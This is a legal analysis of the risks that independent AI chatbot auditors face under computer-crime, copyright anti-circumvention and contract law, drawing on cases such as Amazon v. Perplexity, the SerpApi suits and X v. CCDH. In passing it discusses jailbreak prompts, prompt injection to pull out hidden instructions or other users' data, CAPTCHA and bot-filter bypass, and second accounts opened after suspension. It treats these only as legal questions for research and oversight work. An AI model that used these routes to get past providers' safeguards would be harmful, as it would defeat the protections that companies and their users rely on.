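### Who accesses the site? Amazon v. Perplexity

The fifth case concerns software that uses a website on a user's behalf. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in Assistant that can enter a customer's password-protected Amazon account, look for products and buy them at the customer's request. Amazon sued because the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that hurt Amazon's advertising business.

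Amazon won an early ruling against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. She relied on *Power Ventures* because Perplexity had continued after a cease-and-desist letter. The customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

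On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. The court first reasoned that "whoever" in the statute refers to people and organizations, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It held that the customer was the one using the tool.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The case differed from *Power Ventures* in the route the requests took. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's own machine and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Power had connected to Facebook from its own IP addresses.

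The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI agent. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The court didn't decide whether the customers' access was authorized, and it expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's "ability to regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service". Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the customers.

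On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling had sent the case back to the trial court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims.

The ruling most helps auditors who build tools for other people. Suppose a nonprofit writes a browser extension that sends fifty preset questions through a volunteer's chatbot account and saves the replies. By the court's logic, only the volunteer accesses the chatbot. This makes the nonprofit safer, but any remaining risk under the CFAA falls on the volunteer, who probably has no lawyer.

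A researcher who runs the same extension on a laptop is the user, so the ruling does not protect them, and their access must still be authorized under the earlier cases. A team that runs its audit from a university server is even further from Perplexity's position, because it both controls the software and makes the connection. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises toolmakers to avoid direct connections from their own systems. Even if they do, Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much they help their users, and it is not yet clear how much help would make them liable.

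### What federal prosecutors have promised

The US Justice Department revised its rules for CFAA prosecutions in May 2022. Its policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, bars prosecutors from charging people with exceeding authorized access merely because they broke the terms of a web service open to the public. This includes services with "free or paid registration without human intervention", a description that fits consumer chatbots.

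The policy also addresses the question that *Power Ventures* left open. Prosecutors won't argue that breaking a rule automatically ended a person's permission. One example of such a violation is "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites", which is very close to what Wilson and Mislove had planned. But the department treats access as unauthorized once the owner has revoked it in a clear written message that the person received and understood.

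Prosecutors should also decline to charge good-faith security research, which the department defines as testing a computer for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, mainly to make such systems or their users safer. A test of whether a chatbot leaks other customers' conversations easily fits this definition. A test of whether it flatters patients or ranks job applicants by race probably doesn't, because neither problem is a security flaw in the usual sense. Jailbreaking falls somewhere in between. An auditor outside the definition can still rely on the department's broader position on terms of service.

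Auditors can't fully rely on the Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court and the department can change it. The policy also doesn't affect civil suits (Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*).

### State computer-crime laws

States have their own computer-crime laws, and the federal policy doesn't bind their prosecutors. California's law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Section 502 of its penal code covers a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". Unlike the CFAA, which requires unauthorized entry, this part of section 502 may apply to someone who enters lawfully but copies data without permission.

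So far the difference between the federal and California laws hasn't changed the outcome of the major cases. In *Power Ventures* the Ninth Circuit found that Power had violated both laws, but only from the date of Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the California claim failed along with the federal one, because the court decided both by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers or caused the access.

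The wording poses a greater risk to an auditor than the result did to either company. A customer who accesses a chatbot lawfully but saves its replies with a script the terms forbid has arguably copied data without permission. The customer has good counterarguments, since the replies were addressed to them and OpenAI's terms assign the replies to the user. But the federal gates test doesn't defeat the claim of unauthorized copying, and neither decision dealt with facts like these.

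### Four audits

The table applies the federal rules to four versions of the same study, in which a team uses a script to send a chatbot several hundred questions. "Western states" means those in the Ninth Circuit. The risk ratings are inferences from the cases and cover only the CFAA.

| Audit | What courts have decided | What is inference | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On public pages, without logging in | In the western states, a violation is unlikely where no login exists, but that ruling was preliminary | A chatbot that answers anyone counts as a public page | Low |
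| Through the auditor's own paid account | A bad purpose doesn't make permitted access a crime, nationwide; breaking terms alone isn't a violation in the western states | A ban on scripts doesn't close a gate | Low |
| Through a false account | One trial court held that fake job-site profiles aren't a crime | Other courts would agree, and would treat chatbots the same way | Fairly low |
| Through an account, after a letter revoking access | Continuing is a violation in the western states where the site requires a login | Other regions would follow, and the rule covers researchers as well as businesses | High |

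For a public page, the main doubt concerns what the visitor obtains. hiQ copied existing profiles, whereas a chatbot uses computing power to write each reply on request. That difference shouldn't matter if the test is who may access the page. A CAPTCHA makes the question harder because it restricts access, but it may not be the kind of barrier that counts. *hiQ* suggests that a barrier has to check who a visitor is, as a password does, and a CAPTCHA checks only whether the visitor is human. Whether bypassing a CAPTCHA breaks copyright law is a separate question.

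An auditor with a paid account logs in with the company's permission and sees what any subscriber sees. The argument that this access is authorized weakens if the auditor uses prompt injection to extract other customers' data, which is clearly off-limits. Hidden instructions are harder to classify. The company keeps them from users but includes them in the text the model uses to generate replies, and none of the five cases involved anything similar. A prosecutor following the 2022 policy would have to show that code or configuration, rather than the terms, placed the instructions in a closed area.

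Whether using a false account is a computer crime depends largely on what access the lie gains. An auditor who enters an invented name on a form that accepts any name gets only what an honest customer could have. An adult who registers as a child may get less. Forging a credential to enter a service reserved for doctors would be different, because the company checks who may enter. Using someone else's login without permission to see that person's conversations would also be different, and federal prosecutors still bring such cases.

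A company can turn a low-risk audit into a high-risk one by sending a cease-and-desist letter. It doesn't need a good reason, and the court in *Power Ventures* didn't ask whether Facebook's was fair. An automatic email that suspends one account is more ambiguous, because it may not make clear that every other account is forbidden too. A researcher who opens a second account after such an email is probably in a better legal position than Power was, but none of the five rulings establishes that. A cease-and-desist letter matters less for pages that need no login. The Ninth Circuit thought hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA, even though hiQ had received one.

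## Does getting past a CAPTCHA or bot filter break copyright law?

It can, if the CAPTCHA or filter controls access to a copyrighted work. With a chatbot, it is hard to say what that work would be, so the risk to auditors is probably low. However, the main rulings so far concern search engines and news sites rather than chatbots.

The relevant law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Congress passed it in 1998, when digital technology had begun to let people make near-perfect copies of films, music and software and distribute them widely. Copyright owners were putting digital locks on their works, and Congress made it illegal to break those locks. An auditor testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice isn't pirating anything, but Section 1201 has no general exception for good motives.

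### What a company has to prove

The main ban says that nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out. A company that sues has to show four things:

- **A copyrighted work.** Software, articles and photographs usually qualify. Bare facts don't.
- **A measure that controls access to it.** In ordinary operation, the measure must make users supply information, or go through "a process or a treatment", before they can reach the work. A password is the standard example.
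- **The copyright owner's authority.** A publisher that locks up its own articles has this automatically. A website that displays other people's photographs may not.
- **Circumvention.** This means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure, without the owner's permission.

Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement to be illegal. If it must, auditors have a good defense, because copying a few hundred replies to criticize them is probably fair use.

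Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools for circumvention. One provision covers tools designed mainly to defeat access controls, and another covers tools for defeating copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work once they have it. A researcher who writes a CAPTCHA solver and uses it privately mainly risks breaking the ban on circumvention itself. Publishing the solver with the paper, as scientists often do so that others can repeat their work, could also break the ban on supplying tools. A browser extension that only saves a volunteer's chatbot replies is much safer because it isn't designed to get past any barrier.

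A successful plaintiff can choose to collect damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every question in a 500-question audit as a separate act, the total would be between $100,000 and $1.25 million. The total would be far lower if the filter checked the visitor only once, at the start of the session.

### One filter, two courts

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop programs from scraping its search results. When a request comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends the browser a small piece of code to run, and an ordinary user's browser answers without the user noticing. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells Google's search results to customers through its own API. SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but SerpApi got around it with what its chief executive described as "fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses".

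Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of its claims, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for marketers. Google had described its search results as compilations of public information, only some of which came with copyrighted material. The judge held that SearchGuard, Google's bot filter, doesn't control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains nothing copyrighted. She didn't let Google try that claim again.

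Some results pages also have a Knowledge Panel, a box that may include a licensed photograph. Here Google could identify a copyrighted work, but it hadn't alleged that the copyright owners had authorized the use of SearchGuard to protect their work. The judge didn't accept that a license to display a photograph implies permission to restrict access to it. She let Google amend this part of its complaint.

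Google did so on August 10 by describing its contracts, PPC Land (2026) reported. Its agreement with one unnamed partner required it to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect millions of works from unauthorized access. Google also said Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google, had specifically asked it to use technical measures against scrapers.

The judge dismissed the new complaint on November 9 and gave Google until November 30 to file another (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). It is unclear whether Google did. If it didn't, the case ends "with prejudice", meaning that Google can't bring the same claims again.

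Reddit did better in New York, where on July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of its Section 1201 claims go ahead. Reddit had sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in October 2025 over posts that appeared in Google's results. It said that SerpApi had got past SearchGuard to collect the posts and that Perplexity had used them to answer its customers' questions.

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor can read. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit a home's residents but not other visitors, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. He also thought that at least some excerpts from Reddit posts were probably creative enough for copyright. Reddit had also done enough to show that it authorized SearchGuard, because its contract required Google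 to protect the posts, and Reddit didn't have to approve SearchGuard by name.

The judge dismissed Reddit's claim about tools for defeating copy controls because SearchGuard doesn't restrict what people do with a post once they have reached it.

### Where the judges agree and differ

Both judges held that a company can sue under Section 1201 without owning the copyright, as long as the circumvention injured it. Both thought that disguising automated requests as human ones could count as circumvention. Both also agreed that a company can be liable for supplying the means of circumvention, and Gonzalez Rogers added that this is true even if the company doesn't sell them.

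The two courts differ most clearly on authority. In July, the complaints could explain the difference, because Reddit had described its contract terms while Google had said little more than that it held licenses. That explanation has been weaker since November, when Google lost even though it had described its contracts, including the one with Reddit. Schwartz writes that Google still has to supply details about licensing, ownership and the particular content involved. The California court seems to want the authority tied to specific works, while the New York court accepted a broader grant.

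Both judges ruled only on the pleadings. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Neither court has found that SerpApi broke the law or said that scraping Google is lawful. Other courts don't have to follow either ruling.

This disagreement affects people who audit search engines. Suppose a team uses disguised browsers to record which websites Google ranks first for questions about vaccines. Under the California reasoning, it could collect pages of plain links without breaking Section 1201, but under the New York reasoning, it could break that law if the pages included excerpts from Reddit posts. Reddit's data showed that SerpApi had accessed more than 1.8 billion results pages containing Reddit content in about two weeks of July 2025. No audit would collect nearly that many, but none of the four elements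 depends on volume.

Buying the results from a company like SerpApi may not remove the risk. Judge Engelmayer held that Reddit had plausibly alleged circumvention by Perplexity itself, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. A university that sends its queries through a scraping service does much the same.

### Instructions that bots can ignore

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to instruct automated visitors not to open certain pages, but the file doesn't block access to them. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of violating Section 1201 by scraping its sites despite such instructions. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, also in New York, dismissed that claim because Ziff Davis hadn't shown that the instructions were a technological measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

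By the same logic, a clause in a chatbot's terms that forbids scripts isn't an access control either.

### The request to exempt AI research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. These exemptions don't cover supplying circumvention tools, and they don't release anyone from a contract.

In the round that began in 2023, a petitioner named Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The security company HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, supported him but wanted the exemption to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination and sexual imagery. A group of academic researchers joined them. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the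 value of such research.

The opponents were the software trade group ACT | The App Association, the bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. The disc-protection bodies worried that an exemption could let people break disc encryption, because manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions. A stronger objection was that the researchers hadn't identified any technical protection they needed to bypass. The opponents argued that the obstacle was terms of service, which the Copyright Office can't waive.

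Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed. She called the research valuable and probably noninfringing, but in October 2024 she recommended against an exemption because Section 1201 didn't seem to be what was stopping the research. The Copyright Office document discusses three barriers that researchers had described.

A login is an access control, and hacking through it could violate Section 1201. But the researchers instead described opening new accounts after a suspension or borrowing a colleague's. Most trial courts have held that entering a valid password isn't circumvention, even by someone with no right to use it.

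In Perlmutter's view, rate limits don't control access in the statutory sense, because they require users to refrain from doing something rather than to supply information. Slowing a script down after an error message is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. She also doubted that switching IP addresses was circumvention, though she had little evidence about it.

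She reached the same conclusion about the safeguards that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. An almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. The chatbot processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, and the prompt may defeat the safeguard's purpose without disabling it.

The evidence of harm was thin as well. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, the chatbot from China's Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, but the team hadn't said that Section 1201 deterred it. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, had opened two more accounts and finished his project. The safe-harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues gave no specific example of a study abandoned because of Section 1201. Perlmutter also feared that an exemption could backfire by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

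The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits. But it thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions would be circumvention, because the company had trained the model not to reveal them. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers who said that the law deterred them. NTIA noted that the penalties under Section 1201 can be heavier than those for breaking a user agreement, so the law still matters when a contract already bans the same conduct.

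The Librarian of Congress adopted final rules based on Perlmutter's recommendation (Library of Congress, 2024). Auditors didn't get the exemption they requested, but they now have an official opinion that second accounts and ordinary jailbreaking probably don't violate Section 1201. That opinion doesn't bind a court, and the three barriers Perlmutter examined didn't include CAPTCHAs or filters like SearchGuard. Such a filter fits the statute's description of an access control better than a rate limit does, because the browser has to send back specific information to get in.

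### Applied to a chatbot: an analysis

None of these rulings concerns a chatbot's own bot filter, so applying them to one requires inference. The hardest question for the company would be which copyrighted work its filter protects, and there are five candidates.

| Possible work | Is it copyrighted? | Does the bot filter control access to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The replies | Doubtful, since US copyright requires a human author | Doubtful, since no reply exists until the request gets through |
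| The code of the chat page | Probably, and the company usually owns it | Perhaps, if the filter runs before the page loads |
| The model | Unsettled | Probably not, since users may never reach the model itself |
| The hidden instructions | Possibly, as written text | Probably not, since an ordinary question doesn't reveal them |
| Articles, posts or photos that a reply reproduces | Often | Perhaps, but the filter needs the owners' authority |

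The company's best argument is probably that the filter protects the page code. The company wouldn't face Google's problem with authority, because the code is its own work. The auditor could answer that every visitor receives the code and that the audit doesn't use it, but Engelmayer rejected a similar argument about text that humans can read. The auditor is in a better position if the page loads first and the filter appears only when someone sends a message, because the auditor already has the code by then. NTIA reasoned the same way about rate limits, which take effect only after a user has lawfully reached the interface.

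Material from the web raises the same issue as the SearchGuard cases. A chatbot with web search may quote Reddit posts, and OpenAI, like Google, has a license to use Reddit's content in its AI tools. If such a license requires the company to keep scrapers out, it could supply the missing authority. An auditor can avoid most of this risk by turning web search off, but then the test no longer covers the product as many people use it.

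The company would also have to prove circumvention, which depends on how the auditor gained access. A person who solves a CAPTCHA by hand is using it as intended. If a script runs slowly enough that it never triggers the filter, it may not have bypassed anything. Copying one solved challenge to a hundred other browsers is much closer to what Google accused SerpApi of doing.

Disguise is harder to assess. Some courts have held that getting in by deception, such as with somebody else's password, isn't circumvention, and an auditor could argue that a script posing as a person only deceives the filter. Both SearchGuard rulings weigh against that argument. It is also unclear whether switching IP addresses is circumvention. Perlmutter doubted that it was, but Reddit's complaint, which survived, listed proxy servers among SerpApi's methods.

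An audit through an ordinary account, at a modest pace and without special tools, probably carries little risk under Section 1201. The risk is greater for a team that builds or buys software to get past a CAPTCHA or bot filter.

### The 2027 exemptions

The next round of exemptions is under way. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposed rule on October 28, grouping the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

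It is not yet clear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, lists six, including captioning, disc playback, smart TVs and repair. None of the six concerns AI research, and it doesn't list the other four.

The Office intends to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, but this helps few chatbot auditors. The exemption covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or computers whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. A chatbot runs on the company's servers, so an independent auditor would need the company's permission. In 2024 NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the exemption as covering some tests for biased or discriminatory output, and she declined, partly for this reason.

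The Office also plans to renew two exemptions that let academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to analyze large collections of texts and films. Gayed reports that the Office confirmed this includes compiling training data for AI models. The institution must own its copies or hold a lasting license to them, and the exemptions don't cover testing a company's chatbot.

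## What have companies done to auditors who broke their terms, and did it hold up in court?

In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of one group of researchers, and a second group stopped its study after the company complained. Neither dispute reached a court. X, formerly Twitter, sued a research group in 2023 and lost in the trial court. Its appeal was undecided in early December 2026. All three studies concerned social media, but the rules the researchers allegedly broke resemble the bans on automated data collection that now apply to chatbots.

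### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

New York University's engineering school launched the Ad Observatory in September 2020 to study how political advertisers target people on Facebook. Within weeks it had more than 6,500 volunteers, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). Each volunteer installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?", which gives clues about whom the advertiser wanted to reach.

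Facebook objected before the launch. Mike Clark (2021), one of its product directors, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the company had warned the researchers that summer that the extension would break its terms. On October 16, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook sent a letter citing its ban on bulk data collection and demanding that they stop within 45 days. The researchers continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, apps, pages and platform access.

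Facebook said it acted to protect privacy. According to Clark, the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other information, some of which wasn't public, including data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. He also accused the researchers of programming it to evade Facebook's detection systems. Facebook had offered them its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which he called more comprehensive, but they had declined.

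Damon McCoy, one of the project's leaders, replied that the "users" Facebook was protecting were advertisers who had agreed to make their ads public, according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends, which supports McCoy on the main point. Advertisers' names are still identifying information, but someone who pays to show strangers a political message has a weak claim to keep the message private.

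The technology lawyer Andy Sellars (2020), in *Facebook's threat to the NYU Ad Observatory*, also objected to Facebook calling the extension's data collection "scraping", because the volunteers had chosen to install it and it recorded what Facebook was already showing them. Facebook's terms didn't distinguish this from scraping.

Facebook also said it had acted in line with its privacy program under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In 2019 the company had agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Facebook therefore had some reason to worry about academics using data-gathering tools.

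The FTC rejected this part of the defense within days. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer-protection bureau, sent Mark Zuckerberg a public letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), which called the suggestion that the order had required the ban "inaccurate". Levine wrote that the order didn't stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest" (quoted in Fortune, 2021), and complained that Facebook hadn't asked the agency first. By then Facebook had clarified that the researchers had violated not the order itself but Facebook's own privacy rules, which it had written in response to the order, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*.

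Levine's letter didn't tell Facebook to restore the accounts or settle whether the extension increased the company's legal risk. *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, conceded that it did, but pointed out that so did every business with access to Facebook's APIs and every commercial scraper. It suggested that Facebook had also considered what the research might do to its reputation.

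### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. Starting in March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied the posts in their feeds. The group compared these with all the posts from certain accounts to see which pictures Instagram favored. It reported that pictures of people showing bare skin seemed more likely to appear in the feeds. Facebook disputed the finding.

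In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch at a meeting that the project broke its ban on automated collection. By AlgorithmWatch's account, Facebook also said the add-on violated the EU's data-protection law, because the feeds contained posts by people who hadn't agreed to take part. If the group didn't resolve the matter, Facebook would move to "more formal engagement". AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It decided it couldn't risk a court fight with a company of that size and ended the project in July. Facebook disputed that it had threatened a lawsuit.

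The privacy objection was stronger here than in the NYU case, since an Instagram feed contains posts from private people as well as advertisers. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival and that anyone could check this in its published code. No judge or regulator ruled on the dispute, because the study ended first.

### X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and misinformation online. Its February 2023 report, *Toxic Twitter*, was about accounts that Twitter had banned and then restored after Elon Musk bought the company. CCDH collected 9,615 public tweets from ten of these accounts using SNScrape, a tool that runs searches through Twitter's own search function. CCDH estimated that the ten accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising.

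CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019 and accepted terms that prohibited scraping without Twitter's consent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024). X sued for breach of contract in July 2023. It also accused CCDH of borrowing another nonprofit's login to search tweets on Brandwatch, a paid social media analysis service. X claimed at least tens of millions of dollars in damages, saying that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five companies had postponed planned campaigns.

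On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed every claim in X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). X's lawyers had argued that the case was about data security, but Breyer wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He dismissed the contract claim without deciding whether CCDH had broken X's terms, because X couldn't point to a loss that CCDH would legally have to pay for.

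In California, a company that sues for breach of contract has to show that the breach caused it a loss, and that the other side could have foreseen that loss when it accepted the contract. The foreseeability rule comes from an 1854 English case in which a mill stood idle because a carrier took a week to deliver the mill's broken crankshaft to the firm that was to copy it. The carrier didn't have to pay for the lost profits, since nobody had told him that the mill couldn't run without the part.

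Breyer applied the same rule to CCDH, which couldn't have known in 2019 that Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts, or that advertisers would leave after reading a report about them. X answered that its terms warned users that its policies could change. Breyer called that argument absurd, because any change would then count as foreseeable.

His second reason is more useful to other auditors. Under the First Amendment, a public figure that sues over damaging speech generally has to prove that the speech was false and that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. X wanted compensation for the same kind of harm without taking on that burden, since it hadn't sued for defamation. Courts had already refused to let Food Lion, a grocery chain, use claims other than defamation to recover sales it lost after a television network broadcast an undercover investigation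 of its food handling.

Planned Parenthood did recover the cost of better security from activists who had infiltrated its conferences and secretly filmed its staff. The Ninth Circuit upheld the jury's award because Planned Parenthood would probably have needed the security even if the activists had never published a video. Whether a company can recover money from an auditor therefore depends largely on whether it would have lost that money even if the auditor had collected the data and published nothing. X conceded at the hearing that it had claimed no such loss.

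X then asked to add costs that didn't come from anything CCDH had published, which made the First Amendment less of an obstacle. It said its staff had spent dozens of hours or more working out what CCDH had taken, and that it had paid for new defenses against scraping, possibly more than $100,000 worth. Breyer still refused. There was little left to investigate, because the tweets were public, CCDH had used the site's own search, and its report stated which tool it had used and how many tweets it had collected. He contrasted this with large commercial scraping, which can slow a website down. Keeping its collection small and publishing its methods therefore helps an audit team.

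X's CFAA claim concerned the borrowed Brandwatch login. Breyer rejected it without saying that borrowing a login is lawful. X's only losses were investigation costs and legal fees, which he, following *Van Buren*, didn't count as technological harm. CCDH hadn't damaged any data, and the servers were on Brandwatch's side of the arrangement, not X's.

### Anti-SLAPP laws and the appeal

Breyer could end the contract case early because California has an "anti-SLAPP" law. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit meant to wear down a critic with legal costs, even if it fails. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, or from work in support of such speech. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the court strikes the claim, and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

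X argued that it was suing over data collection, not speech. Breyer held that collecting tweets for a report is newsgathering, which the law also protects, even if the collection broke a contract. When auditors break a company's terms, they almost always do so while gathering evidence. If the law protected only the finished report, a company could get around it by suing over how the data was collected.

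California's anti-SLAPP law doesn't cover federal claims, such as those under the CFAA, and some states have weaker laws or none. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 2019 that the state's anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply in federal court. In November 2024 X changed its terms to send disputes with users to courts in Texas.

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit and still maintained that its claims were about "data security", according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to uphold the dismissal and offered a broader ground for doing so. Under California law, a court can refuse to enforce a contract term if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The three groups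 argued that this makes a ban on scraping void when a company uses it against journalists and researchers working in the public interest.

Breyer had avoided that question. If an appeals court accepted the argument, auditors could break such a clause without being liable at all, which is much more than his ruling gave them. If the court relies only on the lack of damages, the clause stays valid and a company with better evidence of loss could still enforce it. The brief's argument is also difficult to apply, because somebody would have to decide which scrapers are working in the public interest. X, for example, describes CCDH as an activist group posing as a research organization.

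The Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026, and had not yet decided it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges seemed doubtful of X's position: one questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to the ruling.

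### What the commercial scraping cases add

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells web-scraping tools and data scraped from websites. Meta and X both sued it for breach of contract and lost in 2024, for reasons unrelated to public-interest research.

Bright Data collected public pages from Facebook and Instagram without logging in. Meta argued that Bright Data was still bound by the sites' terms because it also had accounts on both. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta. He held that the terms, as worded, governed how people used Facebook and Instagram as account holders and didn't stop anyone from scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had collected anything from behind a login. Meta dropped the case the next month.

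A company can fix a problem like that by rewriting its terms, and Meta's general terms now cover logged-out visitors too. But Meta would still have to show that those visitors had agreed to the terms.

In May 2024 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco dismissed X's scraping suit against Bright Data, partly on copyright grounds, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X only has a license to use them. Alsup reasoned that X was trying to use a contract to control who could copy material it didn't own. Congress has given that power to copyright owners, and federal law overrides state contract law where the two conflict. X also claimed that scraping had burdened its servers, but Alsup found its account of the harm too thin. He allowed X to seek permission to amend its complaint. A well-supported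 claim about overloaded servers would be harder to dismiss on copyright grounds, because it doesn't depend on who may copy the posts.

Other courts give contracts more weight. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that barred a customer from reselling telephone listings, even though copyright didn't protect the listings. LinkedIn also won its contract claim against the scraping company hiQ. Contract claims can therefore succeed, at least against commercial scrapers whose business depends on the data.

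### How these arguments would apply to a chatbot audit

When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI raised this in its defense, not as a claim for damages. The Times was an unusual tester because it was suing the company, but many safety audits also prompt a model repeatedly until it does something it shouldn't.

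The *CCDH* ruling would help an auditor sued by an AI company for breach of contract, though perhaps less than it helped CCDH. This is an inference, since the ruling concerned a social network. CCDH joined Twitter years before it wrote the report. A researcher who opens a chatbot account to test the chatbot can hardly claim that a critical report was unforeseeable, especially under Anthropic's terms, which mention "reputational harms". The First Amendment argument would still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the researcher foresaw.

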